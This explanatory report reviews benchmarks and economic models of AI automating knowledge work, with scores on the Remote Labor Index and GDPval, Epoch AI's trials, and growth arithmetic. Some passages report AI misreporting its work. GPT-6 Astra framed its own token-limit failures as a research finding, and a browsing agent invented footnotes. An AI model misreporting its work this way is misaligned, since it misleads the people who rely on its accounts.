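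| Learning other jobs | Records of most real-world tasks | Most work in competitive industries automated within about a year |

The delay in the middle stage has two causes. The first, which Forethought calls a "paradigm tax", is that AI systems may be worse at using a replacement they invent for the Transformer than at using the Transformer itself. Today's models are good at working with the Transformer because people have written millions of posts and programs about it, but nobody will have written about a replacement when AI systems first invent it. The second cause is that developers now improve training data by copying skills that human experts already have. To go beyond the best experts, AI systems would have to create better examples themselves.

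Forethought argues that these obstacles slow every step by about the same proportion, so progress would still accelerate. In its example, a step that would have taken four months takes six, and the next takes six weeks instead of one month. The conclusion depends on the proportions staying roughly equal. If the second step took six times as long because the new methods had moved further from anything people had written about, both steps would take six months, so progress would not accelerate. Forethought gives reasons to expect a constant proportional slowdown but has no measurements of one.

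The last stage also depends on companies agreeing to share their data. Many regard this data as their main advantage over competitors, and AI developers currently attract business customers by promising never to train on it. Forethought expects developers to offer very high prices, but it also describes how a deal could fail. Suppose three sandwich companies earn $1 each. If all three sell their data to a developer, the industry's profit rises to $9, or $3 each. If only two sell, it rises to $5, but the third company keeps $4 because it controls the scarce data, which leaves the two sellers with $1 between them. Each company would therefore prefer to be the one that holds out, and the other two would not sell either, because they would earn less than their original $1 each.

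The developer could avoid this problem by training a separate model on one company's data and barring competitors from using it. The model would learn more slowly than if many firms pooled their records, and some firms might still not trust the developer to keep the model exclusive. Forethought expects competition to overcome most of this reluctance, since a company whose rival has automated its work will find it hard to keep refusing. Forethought accepts that the model would have to learn skills specific to a single role by shadowing the person who does the job. At the wholesaler, that could mean watching the same clerk through a full year of orders, because some suppliers send an invoice only every few months.

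## How much professional work can current systems do?

The Remote Labor Index gives AI systems freelance projects that someone has already paid for and compares the results with what a professional produced. In October 2025, the best agent's work was at least as good as the professional's on 2.5% of the projects. By November 2026, the figure was 41.3%, for the model described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Two other tests, GDPval and APEX-Agents, cover more ordinary office work. All three report results as percentages, but the percentages measure different things.

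### Three tests of paid work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. These are the mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay in each sector. An occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60% of its O*NET tasks were digital, weighted by ratings such as importance. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and the average task takes a professional seven hours. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes one in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote. The model gets the customer's request and a price list, looks up the relevant standards online and returns a spreadsheet.

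Experts in the same occupation compare the model's work with a professional's, without being told which is which. The usual score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties, so a score of 74% means that the experts preferred the professional's work 26% of the time. The score doesn't measure how much of the job the model can do or whether its work is usable, since a winning file may still need corrections and a losing one may be usable. The experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

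Mercor, the data supplier, built APEX-Agents around three highly paid jobs: investment banking analyst, management consultant and corporate lawyer. Professionals in those jobs wrote the 480 tasks, which take a person about two hours each on average. The model being tested works in a simulated office with no web access and many irrelevant files. For example, to decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law, it has to find the right documents among another client's papers and privacy laws from outside Europe. A language model checks the answer, usually text, against a rubric. Mercor used language models to help make the tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham could not tell how much this made the tasks differ from ordinary work.

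The Remote Labor Index tests models on projects that freelancers had already completed, rather than on newly written ones. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 358 freelancers on Upwork supplied the material, and 240 of the 550 projects collected passed review. The model receives the client's brief and input files. Evaluators must be able to judge the result by looking or listening, so the projects lean towards design, video, architecture and audio. The average project took the freelancer 29 hours and cost the client $633, but the medians were 11.5 hours and $200. Three evaluators decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's, with no partial credit for nearly finished work.

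### Scores in late 2026

The Remote Labor Index has the clearest record of progress:

| Date | Best system | Share of projects |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The latest score, from Fable 5.2, is equivalent to about 99 of the 240 projects, up from six. The other models in Anthropic's comparison scored far lower, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 20.8% and Fable 5.2's predecessor, Fable 5.1, at 17.9%.

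On GDPval, the best model in the original paper, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%. More recent results come from GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, in which a language model compares two AI systems' work on the public tasks. The results become Elo ratings, as in chess, where a lead of *d* points means an expected win rate of

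1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

The software company Vellum lists ratings of 1853 for Fable 5.1 and 1824 for Claude Opus 5 on the second version of this test. The 29-point gap means Fable 5.1 should beat Opus 5 about 54% of the time. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that in November, Opus 5.5 was still ahead of Fable 5.2. But these comparisons include no human work, so the ratings cannot show whether these models do as well as a professional.

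The best APEX-Agents score in Brand and Burnham's review was 30%, by Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The same model scored only 4.2% on the Remote Labor Index. The APEX-Agents score is now badly out of date, but Anthropic's November comparison leaves out that test. It does include AutomationBench, the test of business workflows that Mehta and Chen used, which a program grades. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% on AutomationBench and Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%.

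The breakdown by type of project comes from older results. Scale Labs reports that the first successes on the Remote Labor Index were mainly in report writing, data retrieval, logos, advertising images, and audio work such as separating vocals. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the failed projects and incomplete work in 35.7%. The July results, in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, include examples from three fields. Fable 5 redesigned an engagement ring far better than earlier models did, but gave it crude prongs. It also produced an animated advertisement and a set of floor plans with a bathroom design, but none of the three would have been acceptable as finished work.

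The models' success rate stayed level or rose slightly as the time a professional needed for a project increased. Some digital art and coding that would take a person hours took the models minutes, but they failed at transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. This pattern is consistent with uneven coverage in the training data, although poor audio processing or slow reactions could also explain these particular failures.

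### What raised the scores?

Part of the rise on the Remote Labor Index comes from better test conditions. Brand and Burnham report that agents originally had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July, the Center for AI Safety was giving them up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and, where needed, a graphics processor. A second agent criticised the work and sent it back for revision. The spending limit had also risen from $30 per project to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5. Better conditions can't explain most of the increase, though, because Claude Opus 4.5 already had the longer time limit and extra software and scored less than 4%.

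Instructions can also raise a model's score without new training. Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its files carefully and to look at them as images before submitting them. It then inspected its work this way in 97% of attempts, up from 15%, and experts preferred its work 5 percentage points more often, so the model evidently had some skill it wasn't using.

Developers may also train for the tests. All 480 APEX-Agents tasks and 220 of the GDPval tasks are public, but only 10 of the Remote Labor Index projects are. Fable 5.2 therefore probably did not memorise the answers to the Remote Labor Index, the test on which it improved so much. A developer could still build thousands of practice projects in 3D design and video without seeing any of the private ones. This would in one sense be training for the test, but it would also teach the model skills that clients pay for.

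The pattern of improvement between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 offers some clues:

| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo Sim (controlling robot arms) | 27.6% | 64.9% |
| Chartography (reading charts) | 44.8% | 73.4% |
| Remote Labor Index | 17.9% | 41.3% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 31.4% | 51.4% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (software changes) | 32.4% | 49.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 65.6% | 74.2% |
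| OSWorld 2.1 (using a computer) | 83.5% | 89.3% |
| AA-Briefcase (knowledge work, by rubric) | 61.5% | 66.1% |

The three largest gains are on tests that depend heavily on vision. The Remote Labor Index is weighted towards visual work, so a general improvement in how the model interprets images and space could have raised its score across many kinds of project. However, the tests near the bottom of the table had less room for improvement. Anthropic also promotes Fable 5.2 as its best model for 3D, hardware and motion design, so it may instead have been trained more on design work.

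The robotics result comes closest to showing transfer into a field with little training. Anthropic, quoted by Mowshowitz, says that Fable 5.2 is substantially better at controlling physical robots, even on tasks "on which it has never explicitly been trained". On the simulated test, it beat most systems built specifically for robots. But the model could have been trained on other robotics tasks, and moving a robot arm is very different from knowledge work.

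General improvement seems to explain only part of Fable 5.2's gain on the Remote Labor Index. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale of general ability. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave Fable 5.1 a score of 166, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra 169 each. The two higher-scoring models did about 3 percentage points better than Fable 5.1 on the Remote Labor Index, or about one point for each point on the general scale. The newsletter's 11 November issue gave Fable 5.2 a score of 174. At the same rate, it would have scored about 26% on the Remote Labor Index, well below its actual 41.3%. Three models are weak evidence for a trend, and the relationship could become steeper as models improve, but the result is consistent with Fable 5.2 having improved more at this kind of work than in general.

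Models from different developers also have different strengths, which would be surprising if one general ability explained all their performance. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the model set a record in maths but was behind Fable 5.1 in software. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra's successor, leads the paper's test of 11 technical and professional fields but is also weak at software engineering. The most likely explanation for these differences is what each developer chose to train on, as Karpathy suggested. To measure how much of the recent progress came from those choices and how much from transfer, outsiders would need to know which tasks the models were trained on.

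### What the tests leave out

In a GDPval version of the chair order, the model would be given the purchase order, the delivery record and the invoice, and would have to list the discrepancies. The clerk's job starts earlier, with noticing that something is wrong and finding out who has the missing record. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts provide the full context, which in real life often takes effort to work out. A model performed worse when they gave it less context. They also left out tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, private personal data, a company's own software or communication with other people.

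APEX-Agents makes the model search for what it needs, but the answer is always in the files. At the wholesaler, the answer may instead depend on a warehouse worker remembering that two chairs went back on the van. None of the three tests lets the model ask a colleague or clarify the request. Brand and Burnham add that every task is isolated from the firm's wider policies and strategy, which a worker would have to keep in mind.

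The tests also involve little long-term responsibility. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that need direct contact with a client, such as tutoring, and those that take a long time to show results, such as improving a website's position in search results. A newer test called ORGWorld comes closer to continuous work. It puts models through simulated nine-hour workdays in which duties change and the organisation's rules still apply. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (December 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%. Thirteen of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. Fable 5.2's score is impressive, but a clerk who failed three days in ten would not keep the job. A single day is also too short for the consequences of most mistakes to appear.

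The headline scores also don't reflect how serious a mistake is. A wrong figure in a quote may lose a sale, while a wrong figure in a merger document may lead to a lawsuit, but each counts as one failed task. Kan and colleagues make a related criticism of GDPval, arguing that choosing fields by their share of GDP gives too much weight to work for which nobody would pay for the most advanced models. Their own test leaves out government and real estate for that reason. Leaving them out makes sense for tracking what the best models are worth, but it means the test cannot measure coverage of knowledge work as a whole.

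### From a good score to usable work

*How close is AI to taking my job?* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes an Epoch AI researcher's attempts to hand over three parts of his job to AI in February 2026, when GDPval scores had already passed the human baseline. All three attempts failed. Claude Code built a working copy of an interactive economic model, but the copy's predictions were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that still had so many small errors after two rounds of comments that he would rather have started again. ChatGPT's browsing agent copied an article into a newsletter but made up the footnotes.

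Epoch AI repeated the exercise on a larger scale in October. Mantell and Stewart describe how six models attempted 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, short research reports and data tools. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get, but only one attempt and no help. The two best, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. However, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that every piece of work would have needed revision or been rejected if an employee had submitted it.

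The criteria a model misses are often the ones that matter most. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. A manager who read only the report might have believed this. In another task, Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's style but still put too much information into a chart, while the human designer made a simple one. Models did better at coding and data analysis, where the tasks were clearer.

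Newer models have not closed the gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models in November and found that none met the standard for an employee. Epoch is one small organisation with demanding editors, and its research tasks are probably harder than most office work. But the tasks come from the testers' own work, so they know what a usable result looks like. Hong and colleagues had already dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

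Software shows a similar gap, even though it is probably the best-covered field. FrontierCode 2.0, from the coding company Cognition, grades a change to a program on whether the project's maintainer would merge it, which depends on more than whether the code runs. Fable 5.2 leads Anthropic's comparison with 49.1%, ahead of Opus 5.5 at 45.5%. So even the best model in this comparison fails to produce an acceptable change about half the time. This fits Reed's point about SWE-Bench that passing the automatic tests often isn't enough for maintainers.

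Work that fails this often can still save time. In one of the arrangements that Patwardhan and colleagues analysed, an expert tries the model, checks the result and does the task personally if the result is no good. With a single attempt, the expected time is

*R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

where *R* is the time needed to check the result, *w* is the chance that it is good enough and *H* is the time the expert would take. The model saves time if *w* is greater than *R*/*H*. Suppose that checking a 29-hour freelance project takes two hours. The threshold is then 7%. At the success rate of October 2025, using the model would have raised the expected time to just over 30 hours. At Fable 5.2's rate it cuts it to 19.

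This assumes that the expert notices every failure. If the expert misses one failure in ten, the saving disappears once each missed failure takes about 200 hours to fix. A fix that long is unlikely for a logo but quite possible for a building plan.

Firms also cannot safely leave the checking to another AI system. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human evaluators on older models. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with the 6.3% that people had accepted, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. In the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D model in design software and inspect it to catch this, and that takes many of the same skills as doing the work.

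A judge may also miss what a client would care about, even when the work is text. On AA-Briefcase, Fable 5.2 met 66.1% of the rubric and Opus 5.5 met 61.2%, but their Elo ratings, 1785 and 1800, were close enough to call a tie. The extra criteria that Fable 5.2 met did not make its work preferable overall.

The remaining faults may be getting harder to see. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 almost as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and writes that its unevenness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". A clerk can spot a wrong invoice total in seconds, but noticing that a well-written report rests on a badly designed experiment requires someone who could have designed a better one.

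## How do uncovered tasks limit economic growth?

Suppose AI takes over all the work of the purchasing office except phoning suppliers about shortages. The office can settle disputes only as fast as its clerks can make the calls, however fast the software matches invoices. Economists call such tasks complements, because more of one is worth little without more of the other. How much the calls slow the office depends on how well it can manage with fewer of them, and on how many clerks move from matching invoices to making calls.

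### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Economists who study growth usually treat output as a combination of many tasks. If workers can move freely between tasks, output per worker relative to today is

(*s* · *A*^(σ−1) + 1 − *s*)^(1/(σ−1))

Here *s* is the covered share of the work, measured by what the work costs today. *A* is the productivity gain on covered tasks, so *A* = 10 means a worker with AI does ten times as much covered work in an hour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. If σ is 0, the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions. Tasks are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. When σ is 1, the formula is undefined, and output is *A*^*s* instead.

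With σ = 0.5 and *A* = 10, coverage of 70% gives

(0.7 × 10^−0.5 + 0.3)^−2 ≈ 3.7

times today's output. Other values give:

| σ | 70% covered, *A* = 10 | 90% covered, *A* = 10 | 70% covered, unlimited *A* | 90% covered, unlimited *A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 3.7 | 6.8 | 11 | 100 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 7.9 | no limit | no limit |

When σ is 0, the formula becomes 1/(*s*/*A* + 1 − *s*), which computer engineers call Amdahl's law. It gives the overall speedup of a program when only part of it runs faster. If a program spends 10% of its time on steps that cannot be split between processors, adding processors cannot make it more than ten times as fast.

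Improving AI on the tasks it already covers can raise output as much as covering more tasks, but only up to a point. With σ = 0.5 and 70% coverage, raising *A* from 10 to 100 increases output from 3.7 to 7.3 times today's level, slightly more than raising coverage to 90% instead. Raising *A* to 1,000 increases output only to 9.6 times today's level.

The limits in the last two columns assume that people can change jobs. With 90% coverage and unlimited *A*, covered tasks need no labour, so everyone works on the remaining 10% and does ten times as much of it. Covered tasks also become so plentiful that the economy can manage with relatively less of the uncovered ones, which multiplies output by another ten at σ = 0.5. If displaced workers cannot move, only the gain from plentiful covered tasks remains, and the limits at σ = 0.5 fall from 11 and 100 to 3.3 and 10.

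Knowledge work is also only part of the economy. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* used GPT-4o to classify O*NET tasks and found that people could do about 34% of them remotely. Suppose that AI did practically unlimited amounts of this work, that these tasks made up 34% of costs, and that the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) was 0.5. Output would rise to 1.5 times today's level if no displaced workers moved to other tasks, and to 2.3 times if they all did. Epoch AI assumes that half would move and finds that output roughly doubles.

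### How easily can one task replace another?

Epoch AI uses two industries to show why σ matters. As machines made farming more productive, it shrank to 1–2% of the US economy because people did not want proportionally more food. The British textile industry, by contrast, grew when machines made cloth cheap during the Industrial Revolution. Knowledge work will shrink as a share of the economy, like farming, if σ is below 1, and grow, like textiles, if σ is above 1.

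Epoch AI expects σ, the elasticity of substitution between remote and non-remote work, to be well above 1. Roughly a third of US workers switched to remote work during the COVID-19 pandemic, and output fell less than many economists had predicted. Published estimates of the elasticity between skilled and unskilled workers mostly lie between 1 and 3, and correcting for publication bias suggests a figure near 4. Epoch AI treats 0.5, a common estimate for substitution between food and other goods, as a pessimistic lower bound. In its optimistic case, σ is 10 and automating remote work makes the economy more than ten times as large.

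Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a σ of 0.3 between tasks. Estimates of how easily machines replace labour are mostly between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that σ between tasks must be lower than these estimates, which also include the effect of machines taking over new tasks. They add that the share of US business income paid for computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, although computing power has grown enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen.

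The lower figures seem the better guide to uncovered tasks. During the pandemic, people mostly did their usual tasks from home, which does not show that remote tasks can replace those that must be done in person. Workers also moved the easiest tasks online. Estimates for skilled and unskilled workers compare large groups of people who each do many tasks, so they are weak evidence of whether more invoice matching can make up for fewer phone calls.

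A single value of σ may also be misleading when changes are large. An architect who spends a little more time on drawings might save a builder some work on site, but a thousand times as many drawings would not let builders put up a thousand times as many houses. If σ falls as covered work becomes plentiful, estimates based on small changes will overstate the gains from very large ones.

### Work that produces its own training data

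So far, coverage has been a fixed number. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, make it depend on what the economy produces. In their model, doing a task creates data about that task, whether a person or a machine does it. More data makes machines better at it:

machine productivity = *f* · *D*^η

*D* is the stock of data on the task, and *f* measures how effectively machines use that data. The exponent η is between 0 and 1, so each extra piece of data helps less than the one before. With the η = 0.2 that Farboodi and colleagues use in their simulations, ten times as much data makes a machine about 1.6 times as productive. Firms automate a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a person, so people who do a task by hand are helping to train the machines that replace them.

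The formula comes from research on pretraining, where prediction error falls in a regular way as data grows. Farboodi and colleagues assume that productivity is the reciprocal of that error, possibly raised to some power, and acknowledge that this is a substantial assumption. This assumption fits poorly where work is unusable until it reaches a certain standard. In the model, doing work also automatically produces usable data, but real companies have to record the work and get permission to use the records.

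Whether machines eventually take over every task depends on σ and η. Suppose first that data on one task is useless for any other and that total capital, such as computing equipment, is fixed. Automation is then complete in the long run if σ is at most 1/η, which is 5 when η = 0.2.

When tasks are complements, a task that lags behind becomes scarce and valuable, so firms put more capital and labour into it, and the extra production creates the missing data. When tasks are strong substitutes, capital goes to the tasks that machines already do well. Those tasks then gain more data, and firms have little reason to automate the others. Automation can stall or even reverse if tasks differ enough in how much machines learn from their data.

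The amounts of data show how strong this pull is. Suppose machines get twice as much out of data on programming as out of data on invoices. With η = 0.2 and σ = 0.5, the economy ends up with about 1.5 times as much programming data as invoice data. With σ = 4, which is still below the threshold, it ends up with about a million times as much.

Since η is less than 1, the threshold is always above 1, so an economy whose tasks are complements always reaches full automation in this model. A low σ makes uncovered tasks limit growth more, but it also shifts resources toward covering them. The result requires machines to keep improving at every task as data accumulates, however. If more records of pay negotiations never made a model better at negotiating, people would keep doing that task, and it would remain a bottleneck for the economy.

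In this model, wages under full automation rise at first because better machines make the remaining human work more valuable, but they later stop rising as people crowd into fewer and fewer tasks. If σ is high enough for automation to stall, people keep a fixed set of tasks and their wages keep growing.

### Why the last tasks take so long

With a fixed amount of capital, the share of tasks left to people eventually falls as a power of time, *t*:

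share left to people ∝ *t*^(−η/(1−η))

With η = 0.2, the exponent is −1/4, so the share of tasks people still do halves each time the total elapsed time grows 16-fold. If people still did 10% of tasks after 10 years on this path, they would still do 5% after 160 years. With η = 0.5, they would reach 5% after 20 years. The model's time units do not correspond to calendar years, so these figures only illustrate the shape of the curve. In one of Farboodi and colleagues' simulations, automation advances quickly until it reaches about 95% of tasks, then slows sharply.

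Machines in the model can do these last tasks, but people keep them because machines are too inefficient at them to justify the scarce computing power. A real AI system might likewise be able to handle a supplier's odd invoices after many attempts, but a clerk can do it more cheaply. Whether a firm counts such a task as covered depends partly on the price of computing.

Farboodi and colleagues then let data from one task help with others. A machine's productivity at a task now depends on a weighted sum of data from all tasks, where the weights measure how much each task's data helps. If data from every task can help with every other, either directly or through a chain of tasks, automation becomes complete in the long run whatever the value of σ. For instance, invoice data might help with insurance claims, and claims data might help with medical billing.

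This result requires very little transfer, but weak transfer may take a very long time to have its effect. In simulations where tasks are complements, stronger spillovers give automation a one-time boost without changing its slow long-run pace, and spreading them over more tasks makes little difference. The weights also cannot be negative, even though the transfer experiments described earlier sometimes found that training in one domain made a model worse in another.

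### A data-rich core

Spillovers can be strong within a group of tasks and weak outside it. Farboodi and colleagues divide the economy into a core that starts with plenty of data and a periphery that starts with little, and mention software as a possible core. Machines take over the core first. Core work then produces data mainly useful for more core work, so machines take over the periphery only after enough of that data reaches it.

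They also argue that stronger spillovers within the core can delay automation elsewhere, because a more productive core attracts capital that the periphery could have used. Their formula implies that this depends on σ. The productivity that machines need before firms will use them in the periphery is proportional to

*P*^((σ−1)/σ)

where *P* is machine productivity in the core. If σ is 2 and *P* quadruples, the required productivity doubles, which is the delay they describe. If σ is 0.5, the same improvement cuts it to a quarter, because the economy has more than enough core work and capital becomes cheap relative to labour. Rapid progress in software therefore holds back automation in purchasing offices only if software can take the place of purchasing. If the two are complements, slow automation in purchasing must come from weak spillovers and a lack of purchasing data.

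### Why markets collect the wrong mix

Data from a firm's purchasing office could help other firms for years. But in the model, everyone can use all data for free, so nobody pays the firm for it, and the firm has no reason to consider that benefit when deciding how much to produce. Farboodi and colleagues compare this outcome with the choices of an imaginary planner who cares about future output as well as today's.

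If σ is below 1/η, the planner initially gives more capital to data-poor tasks than the market does, which sacrifices some output now to relieve a bottleneck sooner. If σ is above 1/η, the planner favours data-rich tasks even more than the market does, to build on their lead. The market allocates capital optimally only if σ equals 1/η. The proof covers a simplified economy with two groups of tasks and no workers or spillovers. A simulation that includes workers suggests that the planner's choices also speed up automation when σ is below 1/η.

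Real companies can sell their data, and AI developers can pay experts for practice tasks, so the problem is less severe than the model implies. Farboodi and colleagues treat such payments as a way to start automating tasks that AI cannot yet do. But a developer will usually pay for new tasks that it can profit from itself. The planner collects data on neglected tasks because they hold back everyone else, and a company that collects the same data rarely earns anything from that wider benefit.

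### When capital can grow

Everything changes once firms can build more machines. Suppose that machines do essentially all the work, that the economy invests a share *v* of its output, and that a share δ of its capital wears out each year. If *B* is the output from each unit of capital, output grows each year by at least

*vB* − δ

With *v* = 20%, δ = 5% and *B* = 0.4, growth is at least 3%. If more data doubles *B* to 0.8, growth is at least 11%. Higher output creates more data, which raises *B* again. In Farboodi and colleagues' model, growth keeps accelerating until output becomes infinite at a finite date, even if tasks are complements and extra data brings steeply diminishing returns.

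Neither data nor capital could do this alone. With fixed capital, diminishing returns to data slow progress and leave a long tail of tasks to people. Machines also do not become more productive as the economy builds more of them if the stock of data is fixed. How long people keep the last tasks therefore depends heavily on how fast the world can build chips and data centres.

Growth explodes in the model only if data stays useful forever, machines can eventually do every task, and the economy never runs short of energy or materials. In practice, tax rules and software change, which makes some data out of date. Since output cannot become infinite, the result is best read as a period of accelerating growth that lasts until something outside the model becomes scarce.

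### The weak-link model

Jones and Tonetti call uncovered tasks weak links because they limit output as the weakest link limits a chain's strength. Software accounts for about 2% of US output. They calculate that if AI did everything software does now, in unlimited amounts, output would rise by about 2% with σ = 0.5 and by less than 1% with σ = 0.3. Unlimited amounts of all cognitive work, which they estimate is a third of the economy, would raise output by less than a fifth with σ = 0.3. These gains are small partly because the calculation assumes that no workers move to other tasks.

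Their longer-run model, which builds on the history of automation, does allow such moves. They estimate that since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers have improved at theirs. If firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, the US would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth through 2023. By these estimates, growth has come mainly from moving work to machines that keep improving, and much less from improving machines on a fixed set of tasks. If the measurements are right, they strongly support the importance of coverage.

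That condition is very uncertain because no official statistics record when each task became automated. Jones and Tonetti instead asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how automated each one was in different years, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machines and workers falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

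They simulate future growth in two cases, assuming that research produces ideas that improve machines at every task and that automation speeds up the research. If automation continues at its historical pace across US business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people. The slides for a May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), show 13% growth by 2040 in the fast case.

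In the slow case, growth for about the first 75 years is almost the same whether 3% of tasks can never be automated or all tasks eventually can be. After that, an economy where some tasks can never be automated slows to the rate at which people themselves improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. Growth statistics from the next few decades might therefore be of little use in judging whether full coverage is possible.

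Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that the model cannot direct research at bottlenecks, because a single stock of ideas improves machines at all tasks. Real companies would have a strong incentive to work on whichever task was limiting the others. Farboodi and colleagues' model includes a version of this incentive, since scarce tasks attract production and therefore data. Coey also suggests treating AI systems as digital workers whose numbers can grow much faster than the human population, and doubts that relationships estimated from 40 years of data will still hold once AI arrives.

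Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that σ stops mattering for human labour once people are no longer the weak link. It predicts robots that can do general work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% by 2040. It also predicts that limits such as energy will matter more than labour by then. The claim about σ is consistent with the formula, in which full coverage raises output by a factor of *A* whatever σ is.

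Very high coverage might be nearly as good as full coverage for a while, but a small gap matters most once AI is extremely good at everything else. With σ = 0.3 and *A* = 10, coverage of 99% gives 9.5 times today's output, almost the full tenfold gain. With *A* = 1,000, the same coverage gives only about 310 times today's output, so the uncovered 1% eliminates more than two-thirds of the potential gain.

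The speed of automation matters too. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a review of research on AI and innovation, contrasts Jones and Tonetti's results with a model by Davidson and colleagues. In that model, growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

### Firms can reorganise the work

All of these models start from a list of tasks, but firms can change how they divide up the work. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) treat production as a sequence of steps that the firm can group. If AI does several steps in a row, a person has to check only the final result, so adding another step needs no extra checking but makes it more likely that something goes wrong.

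Suppose that a disputed invoice takes three steps: collecting the records, finding the discrepancy and drafting a letter to the supplier. A clerk needs 10 minutes for each step, or 12 minutes to check AI's work, whether it has done one step or all three. Using AI for a single step never saves time. If AI does all three and has to start again after each failure, the clerk's expected time is

12 / *q*³

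where *q* is the chance that AI gets any one step right. At *q* = 0.7 this is 35 minutes, which is worse than the 30 minutes the clerk would take alone. The two are equal at about 0.74, and at 0.9 the expected time is 16 minutes. A modest improvement in AI can therefore take the firm from not using it at all to using it for every step.

Demirer and colleagues looked for this pattern in O*NET tasks, using data on how people use Anthropic's AI. The steps people give to AI tend to be next to each other. In occupations where the steps suited to AI are scattered, people use it for fewer of them. People are also more likely to give a step to AI in occupations where they give it the neighbouring steps too. This supports the theory, though a GPT model put the tasks in order, and the results show where people use AI rather than how much more they produce.

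Uncovered steps limit growth less than the argument from weak links implies if firms can redesign their work to avoid them. The purchasing office, for example, could replace most of its phone calls by asking suppliers to explain shortages in an online form. The old task list would then exaggerate the bottleneck, and estimates of σ from firms organised in the old way would be too low. But a single uncovered step in the middle of a process can also interrupt a chain of covered steps, which makes it a larger obstacle than its share of the work suggests.

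Automating most of a process can make people worse at the tasks that remain. A clerk who never matches invoices, for example, may not know the suppliers well enough to handle a dispute. In *Workflows and Automation*, the economist Philip Trammell shows that automating the first few tasks in a group may add little output, because workers keep doing some of them to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks brings a larger gain because workers no longer need the practice.

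On the other hand, workers who hand over some tasks can do the others better. Gans and Goldfarb (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation*, 2026) study work in which the quality of the whole is the product of the quality of each task. If ten tasks each reach 90% of the ideal quality, the whole reaches only 35%. A worker with fewer tasks can spend more time on each, so partial automation can raise pay. Jones gives the example of radiologists, whose numbers and pay have risen since the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* adds that firms can redesign the remaining human work, so today's job descriptions are a poor guide to the tasks people will keep.

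### Productivity and profits in 2026

US output per hour outside farming rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) then revised the figure to 2.4%. Growth has averaged 2.3% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. The average since 1947 is 2.2%, so the 2007–2019 period looks more unusual than the recent one.

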